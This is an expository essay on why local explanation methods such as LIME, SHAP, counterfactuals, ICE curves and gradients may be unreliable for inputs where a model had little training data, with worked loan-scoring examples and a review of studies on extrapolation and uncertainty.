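# Why local explanations are unreliable where a model has little training data, and what this does to users' trust

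## Local explanations and the argument against trusting them

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for one input, such as why a bank's model scored one applicant too low for a loan. Researchers have devised many methods for producing these explanations, because most models that predict well are too complicated for anyone to read directly. Each method computes its explanation from the model's own outputs. If the model had few examples of some kind of case to learn from, its outputs for that kind of case may be poor, and the explanations may then be poor as well.

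A bank deciding on a loan might hold records of several thousand past borrowers, with each borrower's income, existing debt and repayment history. It trains a model on these records by choosing the numerical weights of a function so that the function's outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The trained model returns a number for any income and any debt, but the bank can't tell from that number whether it has ever lent to anyone similar.

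Suppose the function is very simple. The score is 20, plus income, minus twice the debt, with both in thousands of pounds, and the bank lends at 55 or above. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £5,000 scores 40, and the bank refuses her. Anyone can explain this invented model by reading the formula, but real models are harder to read. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs, and even that network has 941 weights.

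A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all its inputs, while a local explanation covers one input and perhaps its near neighbours. (*Dimensions of Interpretability*, teaching slides from the Statistical Learning and Data Science group at LMU Munich, adds regional explanations in between.) The two can disagree without either being wrong. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a model on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations in DNA, then explained its outputs for 4,512 others. Adding an epoxide group generally raised the predicted probability of mutation, but for almost all the steroids that contained the group, it lowered the probability very slightly, which agrees with established chemistry. A chemist who had only the global explanation would have wrongly expected the group to raise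 the probability for steroids too.

### Five kinds of method

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It makes up a set of artificial inputs by altering the input in question, runs the model on each, and gives each one a weight according to its closeness to the original. It then fits a surrogate to the results, meaning a simple model (usually linear) that imitates the complex one near that input. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. Formally, for a model $f$ and an input $x$, LIME picks the surrogate $g$ from a family $G$ of simple models that minimises

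$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $z$ runs over the artificial inputs, and $z'$ is a simplified version of $z$, such as a list of which words a document contains. The penalty $\Omega$ grows with the surrogate's complexity. The weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks with the distance $D$ from the original input $x$, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly it shrinks.

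Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. The explanation for one message gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheist group, so the classifier had picked up a quirk of message headers.

Shapley-value methods produce an attribution, a local explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The idea comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their method SHAP on it. Let $F$ be the set of features and $v(S)$ the output to expect when only the features in $S$ are known. Feature $i$ then receives

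$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in expected output when feature $i$ becomes known, and the sum averages that change over every order in which the features could become known. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. Lundberg and Lee call a version of this property "local accuracy", an unfortunate name because attributions with the correct total can still misrepresent how the model reached its output.

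A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model would have given a different output. In the example of Wachter and colleagues, the bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have got her the loan. To find such a case for an input $x$ and a desired output $y'$, they search for the $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

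The first term pulls the output towards the target, and the second keeps the changed case close to the original. In practice they raise $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance $d$, they suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data and adding up the results. This favours changing few features.

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. To draw one, the analyst varies one of a person's features across the values in the data, holds the rest fixed, and plots the model's output at each step. Averaging everyone's curves gives the partial dependence plot, an older, global tool. Goldstein and colleagues showed what averaging can hide by simulating 1,000 cases in which a feature raised the outcome for about half the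 cases and lowered it equally steeply for the rest. The average curve was nearly flat, although the individual curves clearly showed both slopes.

Gradient-based attribution uses the slope of the model's output at the input itself. Baehrens and colleagues define the explanation of an input $x_0$ as $\nabla p(x)$ evaluated at $x_0$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class: a list showing how fast the probability rises or falls as each feature increases. Slopes can mislead where the function levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example in which the output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although it is the only thing that could have moved the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, accumulates the slopes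 along the straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to $x$:

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the invented loan model, the average applicant earns £50,000 and owes £4,000, and so scores 62. The methods give the following results for the refused applicant.

| Method | Result for the applicant who scored 40 |
|---|---|
| LIME (penalty left out) | +1 point per £1,000 of income, −2 per £1,000 of debt |
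| Shapley values | income −20, debt −2, counted from the average score of 62 |
| Counterfactual explanation | an income of £45,000; clearing the debt would give only 50 |
| ICE curve for income | a straight line that reaches 55 at £45,000 |
| Gradient | +1 for income, −2 for debt |

They are consistent with each other because the model is linear, with the same slopes everywhere. When a model is nonlinear, the methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two features, with a baseline of 0 for both and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credit the whole output to the first feature, while the Shapley calculation gives each feature half. Both calculations are correct, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

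### Explaining the model and explaining the world

An applicant who learns that she was denied a loan because of her low income could conclude that the bank's model responds to income, or that people on low incomes fail to repay. The explanation supports only the first conclusion. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who believes someone is trustworthy because he is a Capricorn. Citing the star sign correctly explains the belief but gives no information about whether he is trustworthy. Similarly, some of the counterfactuals from their law-school network improved a student's predicted grade by changing the student's recorded race, which is evidence that the network depends on race but not that race affects grades.

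Whether Shapley values describe the model or the world depends on how $v(S)$ is defined. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two definitions. The interventional definition fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while the observational definition uses values that tend to accompany the known ones in the data. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to American health-survey data, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index received no credit under the interventional definition, as expected for a feature the model never uses. It did receive credit under the observational definition, because it correlates with features the model uses.

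Chen and colleagues argue that the right definition depends on the purpose, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset up to ten features to their averages in that order. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted log odds of default much faster. This result was almost guaranteed because, in a logistic regression, setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly that feature's interventional value, so the test repeats the calculation used to produce the ranking.

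In their second, more informative experiment, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, and fitted a sparse linear model. Ranking genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values. A biologist looking for genes wants credit spread over all the informative ones, including those the model happened to leave out.

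*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) traces such disputes to unclear goals. An auditor studies the model to check it, and may care how it behaves even on unrealistic combinations of features. A scientist wants to learn about the phenomenon, and can use only the properties of the model that correspond to something in that phenomenon. Calling an explanation unreliable can therefore mean that it misdescribes the model, or that it describes the model accurately where the model itself represents the world poorly.

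### The argument in premises

The case against trusting local explanations appears in compact form in SLDS LMU's *Increasing Trust in Explanations*, an undated lecture from the same Munich group. According to the lecture, a local explanation should make a model interpretable and should also reveal whether the model is trustworthy. To that end it should be accurate, giving true insight into the model's inner workings, and robust, so that similar cases with similar predictions get similar explanations. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

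1. A model's outputs are unreliable in sparse regions, the parts of the input space with few or no training examples.
2. Methods compute local explanations from the model's outputs, and some of those outputs come from sparse regions.
3. So an explanation computed from outputs in sparse regions is unreliable.
4. Users expect explanations to be accurate and robust.
5. An explanation that fails in either respect undermines users' trust in the explanation, and then their trust in the model.

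Premise 1 describes a tendency, and its strength needs to be measured. For example, if repayment rose in a straight line with income, the bank's simple formula would still work for incomes that no past borrower had. The first half of premise 2 follows from how the methods work, but how often they draw on sparse regions is an empirical question, and it varies by method. The lecture lists LIME, counterfactual explanations, Shapley values and ICE curves as exposed to this problem because they make up inputs, whereas a plain gradient uses only the function's slope at the input itself.

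Step 3 is the weakest step in the argument. Suppose an applicant to the invented bank has an income of £400,000 and no debt, far beyond anyone in its records. The model's score is 420, and an attribution that credits the high score to income describes the formula perfectly. It may still be worthless as a guide to lending, because no data support the formula at that income. Baehrens and colleagues recognised early that their gradient explanations follow the model by definition and so reflect its shortcomings. The lecture defines accuracy as insight into the model's workings. By that standard, extrapolation (the model's production of outputs where the data do not settle them) does not by itself make an explanation inaccurate. Step 3 therefore needs either a further reason why explanations misdescribe models in sparse regions, or a different sense of "unreliable".

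Premises 4 and 5 are claims about people, so only studies of people can support them, and the lecture cites none. Premise 5 also relies on the assumptions that users notice when an explanation fails and that they then lose trust in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed, and a user might lose confidence in one explanation but still trust the model. The refused applicant sees only one explanation and has nothing to compare it with. If it is wrong and she cannot tell, she has no reason to lose trust, and her trust may stay higher than the explanation deserves.

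## What it means for a model to have little training data in a region

To test premise 1, that a model's outputs are unreliable in sparse regions, we must first decide which regions are sparse. Examples come from some process, such as people applying to the bank for loans, and the density $p(x)$ describes how that process distributes them over the possible inputs. The probability that a new example falls in a region $A$ is $P(A)=\int_A p(x)\,dx$, so a training set of $n$ examples has on average $nP(A)$ of them in $A$. If the bank holds 4,000 records and one applicant in 2,000 comes from some region, it can expect two records from there. A region is sparse when the expected number of examples is small compared with the number the model would need to determine the outcome there.

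The support of the data is the set of inputs where the density is above zero. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define extrapolation as prediction outside the support, which is convenient for proofs. In practice, people have only a finite sample and have to guess at the support. Thin support, where there are few records, is also a problem because two records determine an output little better than none. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) draws this distinction when describing where several models failed, noting that some of the test data had thin support and were perhaps not entirely outside it.

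A definition of "little training data" has to cover four applicants to the invented bank. Suppose the bank has lent to many students earning around £15,000 and many professionals earning £45,000 to £100,000, but to nobody in between. The refused applicant, on £30,000, falls in the gap between these two clusters. Another applicant earns £16,000 and owes £40,000. Many past borrowers had that income and many had that debt, but only high earners owed so much. A third applicant has an ordinary income and debt but is self-employed, as only a dozen past borrowers were. The fourth, the applicant on £400,000, earns far more than any past borrower.

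### The convex hull

A common definition counts a prediction as extrapolation if the input lies outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex shape that contains every training point. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The applicant on £400,000 is clearly outside it. The applicant in the gap between the clusters is inside, because the band also encloses that empty space. The low earner with the large debt is outside, but he would be inside if the bank recorded one borrower like him in the far corner, because the band would then enclose everything between that borrower and the rest.

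Defining a region with little training data as anywhere outside the convex hull of the training examples fails when there are many features, because almost every new example then falls outside the hull unless the training set is enormous. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about $N$ examples drawn evenly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new example lands inside the hull tends to 1 if $N>2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if $N<2^{d/2}/d$. As a rough guide, that threshold is about 50 examples for 20 features and 11 trillion for 100. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that this happens because volume in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outer 5% of the radius holds more than 99% of the volume.

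Real data behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues passed the ImageNet photographs through a trained network and kept a random selection of the features it computed. With 10 features, 90% of the test images were inside the convex hull of a million training images. That share fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. This can happen even if the data lie along a single curve, because a curve that bends through many dimensions has a high-dimensional hull.

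Balestriero and colleagues conclude that models with excellent test results are extrapolating nearly all the time, so being outside the convex hull of the training data doesn't indicate how well a model will do. This is a good objection to the hull, but it doesn't show that models work well where data are scarce, because the test images came from the same source as the training images. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also finds that image test sets lie outside the hull, but only to a limited extent. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes an enlarged hull as a less conservative boundary, but enlarging the hull doesn't remove the gap inside it.

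### Density

A definition based on density handles the gap and the unusual combination correctly, since few or no examples lie near either applicant. But someone has to choose the threshold, and density depends on how the features are measured. Incomes of £400,000 and £800,000 are far apart in pounds but close on a logarithmic scale. With ten features cut into ten bands each, there are ten billion cells and almost all of them are empty, so any estimate of density has to use data from neighbouring cells. The definition may also flag applicants who are rare in ways that don't affect the model's output, such as someone born on 29 February when the model gives birthdays no weight.

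Density can pick out the self-employed applicant only if the bank's records include employment status. She is then in a sparse region once the bank counts the self-employed separately. Without employment status, she looks like thousands of other applicants. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, include an extreme case of such missing information. They trained models to predict the remaining life of jet engines with one kind of fault, then tested them on engines that could also have a second kind. The sensor readings overlapped widely and the type of fault was not an input, so nothing in the inputs marked the test engines as new.

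### How each kind of model fills the space

A trained model's output in a sparse region depends heavily on the model's form. A linear model uses the same slopes there as everywhere else, which is how the bank's formula produced 420 for the applicant on £400,000.

A decision tree uses a series of thresholds to divide the inputs into cells and returns a constant in each cell, typically the average outcome of the training examples there. If the highest threshold for income is £90,000, changing income from £95,000 to £400,000 doesn't change the output. Random forests and boosted trees combine the outputs of many trees, so their output also stays constant once income is above the highest threshold in any of the trees.

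Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged. With one input and one hidden layer, such a network computes

$$f(x)=c+\sum_i a_i\max(0,\,w_ix+b_i).$$

Each term bends once, at $x=-b_i/w_i$, and beyond the outermost bend the function is a straight line. Xu and colleagues found that trained networks became almost perfectly straight just outside the range of the data, although the outermost bend could in principle be far away. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3. The slope at $x=3$ is about 6, so a ReLU network continues roughly as $6x-9$, which gives 27 at $x=6$ instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, which level off, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

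Kernel methods predict from similarity to the training examples. With the most common kernel, the prediction is

$$f(x)=m+\sum_i \alpha_i\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $m$ is a default value and the length $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades. Far from every $x_i$ the whole sum vanishes and only $m$ remains. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) combines this behaviour with a tree, moving smoothly from the cell's constant to a kernel prediction as the input leaves the data behind.

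Suppose a bank's records only cover applicants who earn up to £100,000. Four models closely match the bank's scoring formula in that range, but they give very different scores to an applicant who earns £400,000 and has no debt.

| Model | Score at £400,000 |
|---|---|
| Linear | 420 |
| ReLU network whose slope drops from 1 to 0.5 at £95,000 | 267.5 |
| Trees whose outermost cell averages 115 | 115 |
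| Kernel method with the average score as its default | 62 |

At £100,000 the ReLU network is only 2.5 points below the linear model. Because their slopes differ slightly, the gap grows to 152.5 points by £400,000.

Lawal and colleagues showed the effect by training models on buildings with glazing up to 25% and predicting the heating load at 40%, where the observed average was 25.4 kWh/m². Two tree-based methods predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25% glazing. ReLU networks continued the trend and predicted 24.5. A Gaussian process (a kernel method that also produces error bars) moved back towards its default value and predicted 21.9.

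The outputs of large networks don't always continue in a straight line beyond the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets and found that as inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often moved towards a constant, close to the best single answer a model could give without using the input. They also found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network. Rocha and colleagues reconcile this with their own result by limiting the straight-line account to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers. They add that the constant may be more dangerous than the straight line, because a plausible middling answer arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

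### Why equally good models disagree

Developers usually choose between models by their error on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. If two models are identical outside a region $A$, and the error on any one example is at most $L$, their average errors can differ by at most $P(A)L$. If one applicant in 2,000 falls in $A$, a test set of 1,000 applicants would contain nobody from the region about 61% of the time. The two models would then get the same score, however much they disagreed inside the region.

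D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data. They found that changing only the random seed could produce models that behaved differently in new conditions, in applications from medical imaging to language processing. They trace this partly to combinations of features missing from the training data. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so the data don't determine whether a model should respond to the animal or the sand.

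Statisticians call the set of equally accurate models the Rashomon set. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that if one model refuses a loan applicant and an equally accurate one would accept her, she has grounds to question the refusal. But the models in a large set need not disagree much. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that the size of the set matters less than how far the predictions overlap, and that disagreement may be much milder than worst-case analysis suggests. Disagreement changes the decision only if the scores fall on different sides of the decision threshold. All four scores in the table are above the bank's threshold of 55, so the applicant gets her loan whichever model the bank uses.

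### Two kinds of uncertainty

A sparse region can also be defined as one where models disagree, but this disagreement must be distinguished from ordinary noise. Suppose 1,000 past borrowers earned £50,000 and owed £4,000, and 80 of them defaulted. The bank can't say whether the next such borrower will repay, but it knows the risk is about 8%, and another thousand records would hardly change that estimate. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome. Now suppose the bank has lent to two people earning £400,000 and both repaid. The true default rate could be 1%, but even a rate of 40% would produce two repayments 36% of the time. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as more data arrives.

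If $f$ ranges over models that fit the data about equally well, the total variance of the outcome splits into the two kinds:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_f\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,f)\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_f\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,f]\bigr)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The first term averages the noise that each model predicts, and the second measures how much the models' predictions differ. Under an uncertainty-based definition, a region is sparse where the second term is large. An advantage of this definition is that it ignores features that no model uses, such as the leap-day birthday. The second term also tends to be larger where density is lower. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) reports that models in an ensemble disagreed more on test points with lower estimated density.

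Low disagreement between models is weak evidence that a region is well covered, because it depends on which models are compared. A hundred trees can all return about 115 for the applicant on £400,000 because none of them can extrapolate. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that a popular approximation for estimating epistemic uncertainty in neural networks gave error bars about as narrow between two clusters of data as at the clusters themselves. A more exact calculation on the same kind of network gave wider error bars in the gap, so the approximation was at fault. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that this approximation and another common one were often more confident in the gap than at the data.

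### How unreliable the outputs are

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, describe machine-learning models as "notoriously bad at extrapolating to completely unseen instances", but measured results are more mixed. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, five datasets required predictions entirely beyond the training range of one variable. The typical error grew only 1.4-fold for a power plant in hotter weather than any in the training data, but 70-fold for the water resistance of yachts at speeds above the training range, because resistance rises steeply just beyond that range. Across the five datasets, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it 46% of the time on average.

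Recent models with broader training also have this problem. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine networks pretrained on large collections of tables so that they can predict from a new table without further fitting. The researchers gave the networks data from one population and tested them on another, for instance predicting voter turnout in the American South from data on the other regions. They report drops of between 0.003 and 0.060 in ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although their breakdown also includes a few slight improvements. The drops are modest, and populations can differ in ways other than sparse inputs, so the study is only loosely relevant to premise 1.

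A model can also extrapolate perfectly. Rocha and colleagues give the example of $|x|$, which consists of two straight lines. A ReLU network trained on a range that includes the corner extends both lines with almost no error at any distance. For perfect extrapolation, they say, the model must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the data must determine which of the functions it can represent is the true one. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but after training on three teeth it won't produce the other forty-seven. These conditions are stricter than most uses require. The power plant models were probably not exact, and their errors still grew little.

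So a lack of data removes the evidence for an output, but the output may still be right, and it is hard to tell when it is. Lawal and colleagues tuned each model's settings on held-out data from the training range, then checked whether the gains carried over to new data. The rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.33 when the new data came from the same range, but 0.04, no better than chance, under the most severe shifts. The bank likewise can't tell from its records which of its four models gives the score closest to the truth until enough people earning £400,000 have borrowed from it and either repaid or defaulted.

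## Explaining an input that lies in a sparse region

Premise 2 most clearly holds when the explained input itself has few training examples near it, like the applicant earning £400,000. The explanation then depends on extrapolation even before the method generates any artificial inputs.

### Three models that fit the same data

Suppose the data follow $y=x$ for inputs from 0 to 1, with some scatter, and a user wants an explanation at $x=2$. Model A is $f(x)=x$. Model B is a step function with very small steps that follows $x$ up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, much as boosted trees would. Model C is $f(x)=x+0.4x(x-1)$, which stays within 0.1 of Model A between 0 and 1 and has slope $1+0.4(2x-1)$.

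| Explanation at $x=2$ | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Slope | 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Attribution to $x$, counted from the average output | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.37 |
| Nearest input with an output of 3 | 3 | none | 2.09 |
| Nearest input with an output of 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.93 |

Every entry describes its model correctly. A user of model B learns that small changes in $x$ have no effect, while a user of model C learns that they have more than twice the effect they have in model A. The models agree only in the last row, because that counterfactual lies between 0 and 1, where the data keep the three models' predictions similar. So data can still support an explanation of an input in a sparse region if the explanation refers to an input in a region with data.

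More data from the same range would settle only part of the disagreement. If the outcomes scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the analyst has 50 records spread evenly from 0 to 1, model C will fit them better than A about one time in five even when A is true. Thousands of records in that range would rule out C, but they wouldn't rule out B, because its steps can be arbitrarily small, or a model that equals $x$ up to 1 and then bends. Only records beyond 1 could rule out either of these.

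*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary pick from many equally accurate models. Explanations of such models can differ even within the range of the training data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared ten models on each dataset and found a feature that ranked first of 20 for some models and eleventh for others, although the models were almost equally accurate. In the example, C's slope runs from 0.6 at $x=0$ to 1.4 at $x=1$, while A's is 1 throughout. But the data limit the disagreement in this range, because any model that stays within 0.1 of A from 0 to 1 must have an average slope between 0.8 and 1.2 over that interval. The data place no such limit on the slope at $x=2$.

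The example doesn't support the idea that explanations misdescribe models in sparse regions, and if anything it suggests the reverse for some models. Around $x=2$, a linear surrogate fits A and B exactly. ReLU networks and trees also tend to become straight or flat outside the data, which makes them easier to describe. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a gradient is informative about a model once the user knows that gradients change only slowly between neighbouring inputs. A user who knew this about model B could conclude from its gradient that its output is nearly flat around $x=2$, but not that $y$ is.

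### Putting a range on an attribution

An analyst could report how much the attribution varies across the models that fit the data, instead of reporting one model's attribution. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) starts with the linear case. If feature $i$ has weight $w_i$ and the baseline value is $\tilde{x}_i$, its attribution is $w_i(x_i-\tilde{x}_i)$, and so

$$\mathrm{sd}(\text{attribution}_i)=|x_i-\tilde{x}_i|\;\mathrm{sd}(w_i).$$

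Suppose the slope estimated from the records is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the baseline is 0.5. At $x=0.6$ the attribution is 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.01. At $x=2$ it is 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The uncertainty grows with distance from the baseline, which is different from growing where data are scarce. The two often coincide because analysts usually choose a baseline in the middle of the data.

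The range from 1.35 to 1.65 also leaves out the attributions from models B and C, 0.5 and 2.37, because the calculation assumes that the true function is a straight line and neither model is one. A more flexible family of models would give a wider range. *Explaining the Uncertain* (2023) carries the uncertainty of a Gaussian process through to its Shapley values, and reports that training on all the data instead of a quarter of it generally narrowed the ranges. Gaussian processes still assume how smooth the function is, and at $x=2$ the range depends mostly on those assumptions. A range over every equally good model would avoid this, but *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) notes that nobody can compute the full set except for linear models with squared error.

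### Uncertain predictions and unstable explanations

The most extensive experiments on the question are in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026). They tested whether a model's epistemic uncertainty about an input predicts how reliable an explanation of that input will be. The experiments used four tabular datasets, on wine quality, dry bean varieties, rice varieties and the location of proteins in cells, and a set of photographs of healthy and diseased tomato leaves. Five types of model were trained on the tabular data: logistic regression, random forests, a neural network and two kinds of boosted trees.

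The researchers estimated epistemic uncertainty from the spread of predictions. For the random forest, this was the variance across its 100 trees. For logistic regression, they refitted the model on 20 resampled versions of the data, and for the neural network, they ran each input 50 times while randomly switching off units. Boosted trees have no similar estimate that is quick to compute, so they used the uncertainty of a separate random forest.

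To measure the stability of an explanation, they added noise to the input and explained it again. They ranked the features by the size of their attributions before and after, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs of features in the same order}-\text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

$\tau$ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The rice data has seven features, and so 21 pairs of features. If two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring features, $\tau$ is about 0.90.

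In their first analysis, Mikriukov and colleagues averaged the uncertainty and the stability over up to 100 inputs at each noise level, then correlated the two averages across levels. Nearly all the correlations were strongly negative, and on the leaf images the rank correlation was −1 for both explanation methods. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because noise both makes the inputs less familiar and scrambles the explanations. Both averages therefore move as noise increases, whether or not uncertainty is informative about a particular explanation. Each correlation also rests on seven points at most. Some of the tests with deliberately misleading inputs had only three noise levels, and with three points a rank correlation of −1 occurs by chance one time in six.

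A comparison of individual inputs is more convincing. Mikriukov and colleagues took the random forests for wine, beans and rice, sorted the unaltered test inputs into thirds by uncertainty, and drew 50 from each third. They added the same amounts of noise to every input, at most a tenth of a feature's standard deviation, and repeated this with ten random draws. On all three datasets and at every noise level, SHAP explanations were most stable for the low-uncertainty inputs, a little less stable for the middle third and much less stable for the high-uncertainty inputs. The amount of noise can't explain this pattern, because it was the same for every group.

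They also calculated the gain from withholding explanations for the most uncertain half of the inputs. The table gives the mean $\tau$ before and after withholding them. TreeSHAP is a fast way to compute Shapley values for tree-based models.

| Data | Random forest with TreeSHAP | Neural network with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.740 → 0.777 | 0.747 → 0.725 |
| Beans | 0.821 → 0.937 | 0.635 → 0.692 |
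| Rice | 0.879 → 0.965 | 0.751 → 0.811 |

For the random forests, the average number of reversed feature pairs fell from about 11 to 4 out of 120 on the bean data, but only from about 7 to 6 out of 55 on the wine data. These gains probably overstate how well uncertainty identifies fragile explanations. The researchers pooled copies of each input at ten noise levels and measured uncertainty on the noisy copies, so withholding the most uncertain half also tends to withhold the noisiest copies.

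Withholding the most uncertain inputs lowered the stability of LIME's explanations for the neural network on wine, and stability fell slightly further, to 0.722, when 70% of inputs were withheld. Mikriukov and colleagues describe stability here as nearly constant and attribute this to a weak signal, since the network's uncertainty varied less across wines than across beans or rice. Whether uncertainty is linked to unstable explanations depends on the data, the model and the explanation method.

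### Sparse data or a class boundary

Even where the link is strong, it may have little to do with sparse data. The three-model example shows why explanations would differ between models trained on the same data, but not why one model's explanation would change when the input moves slightly. Model B's slope, for instance, is 0 at $x=1.9$, $x=2$ and $x=2.1$. An explanation in a sparse region can be stable under noise and still be arbitrary, so the instability that Mikriukov and colleagues measured needs another cause.

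Near a class boundary, a small change to an input can switch the model's answer from one class to another, and the reasons for the output may change with it. A random forest's trees also disagree near boundaries. Many of the trees divide the data so finely that most cells contain examples of only one class, in which case each tree votes either 0 or 1. If a share $p$ of the trees vote for a class, the variance across trees is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when the vote is evenly split and is about 0.05 when 95 trees out of 100 agree. An even split might occur because the forest has no nearby examples, or because it has thousands, half from each class.

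*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020), which Mikriukov and colleagues cite for their forest estimate, counts only reducible uncertainty as epistemic. Plain variance across finely divided trees doesn't meet this definition, because where the classes truly mix, the trees keep disagreeing however much data is added. Other estimates have a similar problem. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) used an entropy-based measure meant to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but the epistemic part still rose for a random forest when the classes overlapped more, and rose slightly when the researchers assigned more labels at random.

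The results of Mikriukov and colleagues hint at the same thing. The wine and rice problems both have two classes, and wine has more training examples (4,547 against 2,667), yet the forest's average uncertainty was about three times as high on wine (0.083 against 0.026). Wine has more features, which spreads its examples more thinly, but the researchers attribute the uncertainty to noise from subjective quality ratings.

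Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* that explanations tend to be less stable where classes overlap. They computed SHAP attributions on ten tabular datasets. For each test input, they sampled 30 nearby points and recorded the largest change in the attributions per unit of distance. They compared this with three estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, which reflects how much the classes overlap. Most of the correlations were positive, meaning that attributions were generally less robust where the classes overlapped more. With an estimate based on nearest neighbours, for instance, the correlation was 0.56 on one dataset and 0.68 on another, although it was negative on three of the ten.

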